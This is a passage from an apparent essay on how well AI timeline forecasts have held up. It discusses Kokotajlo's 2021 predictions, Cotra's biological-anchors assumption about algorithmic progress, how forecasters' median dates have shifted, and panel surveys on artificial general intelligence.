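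AI Digest's survey has a similar result. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak support for the respondents' median date of 2030, though the project's announcement of the 2026 survey suggests that they would naively put AI on track for human-level machines in that year.

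Epoch AI notes that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree in this way, and Erdil has argued that the most important changes are several decades away. A year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement. Nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right, so neither study shows that skill at short-range forecasting is useless for long-range forecasting.

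### Resolved forecasts and revised dates

Very few forecasts of five years or more can be checked against outcomes yet. One of the best known is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right. His errors included predicting that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen.

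This is impressive but hard to score. The post was a story without probabilities, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. One good forecast is also less surprising when many people have published forecasts and readers remember the successful ones.

Some long-horizon forecasts can be scored in part because their inputs can be checked before their main prediction. A comment on the LessWrong edition of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander on Cotra's biological anchors. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing. He says Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%.

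Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient if they improve by 30% a year, and 243 times as efficient if they improve by 200% a year. The shortfall is a factor of about 65, or roughly four and a half years of progress at the rate in her model. The 200% figure is only an estimate, though Kwa and Whitfill and colleagues use higher estimates.

Cotra had said that she was least certain about her assumption for algorithmic progress, which came mostly from a study of efficiency on an old image-recognition task. Algorithms seem to have improved much faster on the harder tasks at the frontier, perhaps because researchers had already found the easy gains on the old one. The 2022 tournament measured algorithmic progress in much the same way, and the superforecasters' ranges implied improvements of 23% to 58% a year. Both forecasts used a well-documented predictor in place of progress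 on frontier tasks, which mattered more.

Forecasters often revise their dates for events that haven't happened yet, but a revision shows only that they have changed their minds. Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2052 to around 2040 within two years. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025. By the end of that year, his median for the slightly easier automated coder was early 2032, and by April 2026 it was mid-2030. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project explains that he shortened his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four and lowered the task horizon he thought necessary.

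If someone's forecasts use all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Lifland's dates moved later and then earlier, so they at least didn't drift steadily in one direction. The size of his revisions is more informative. His median shifted by well over a year twice in about twelve months, first mostly because of changes to a model and then mostly because of new results. A range of only two or three years around any of these dates would have been too narrow to cover his revisions.

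Larger groups of forecasters change their views more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute also reports a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

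None of these dates can be tested soon unless AI arrives much earlier than the panel expects. The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An affirmation would badly surprise both groups, although the experts gave it nine times as much probability. Otherwise, the result will do little to show which group forecast better, because they gave that outcome 99% and 91%.
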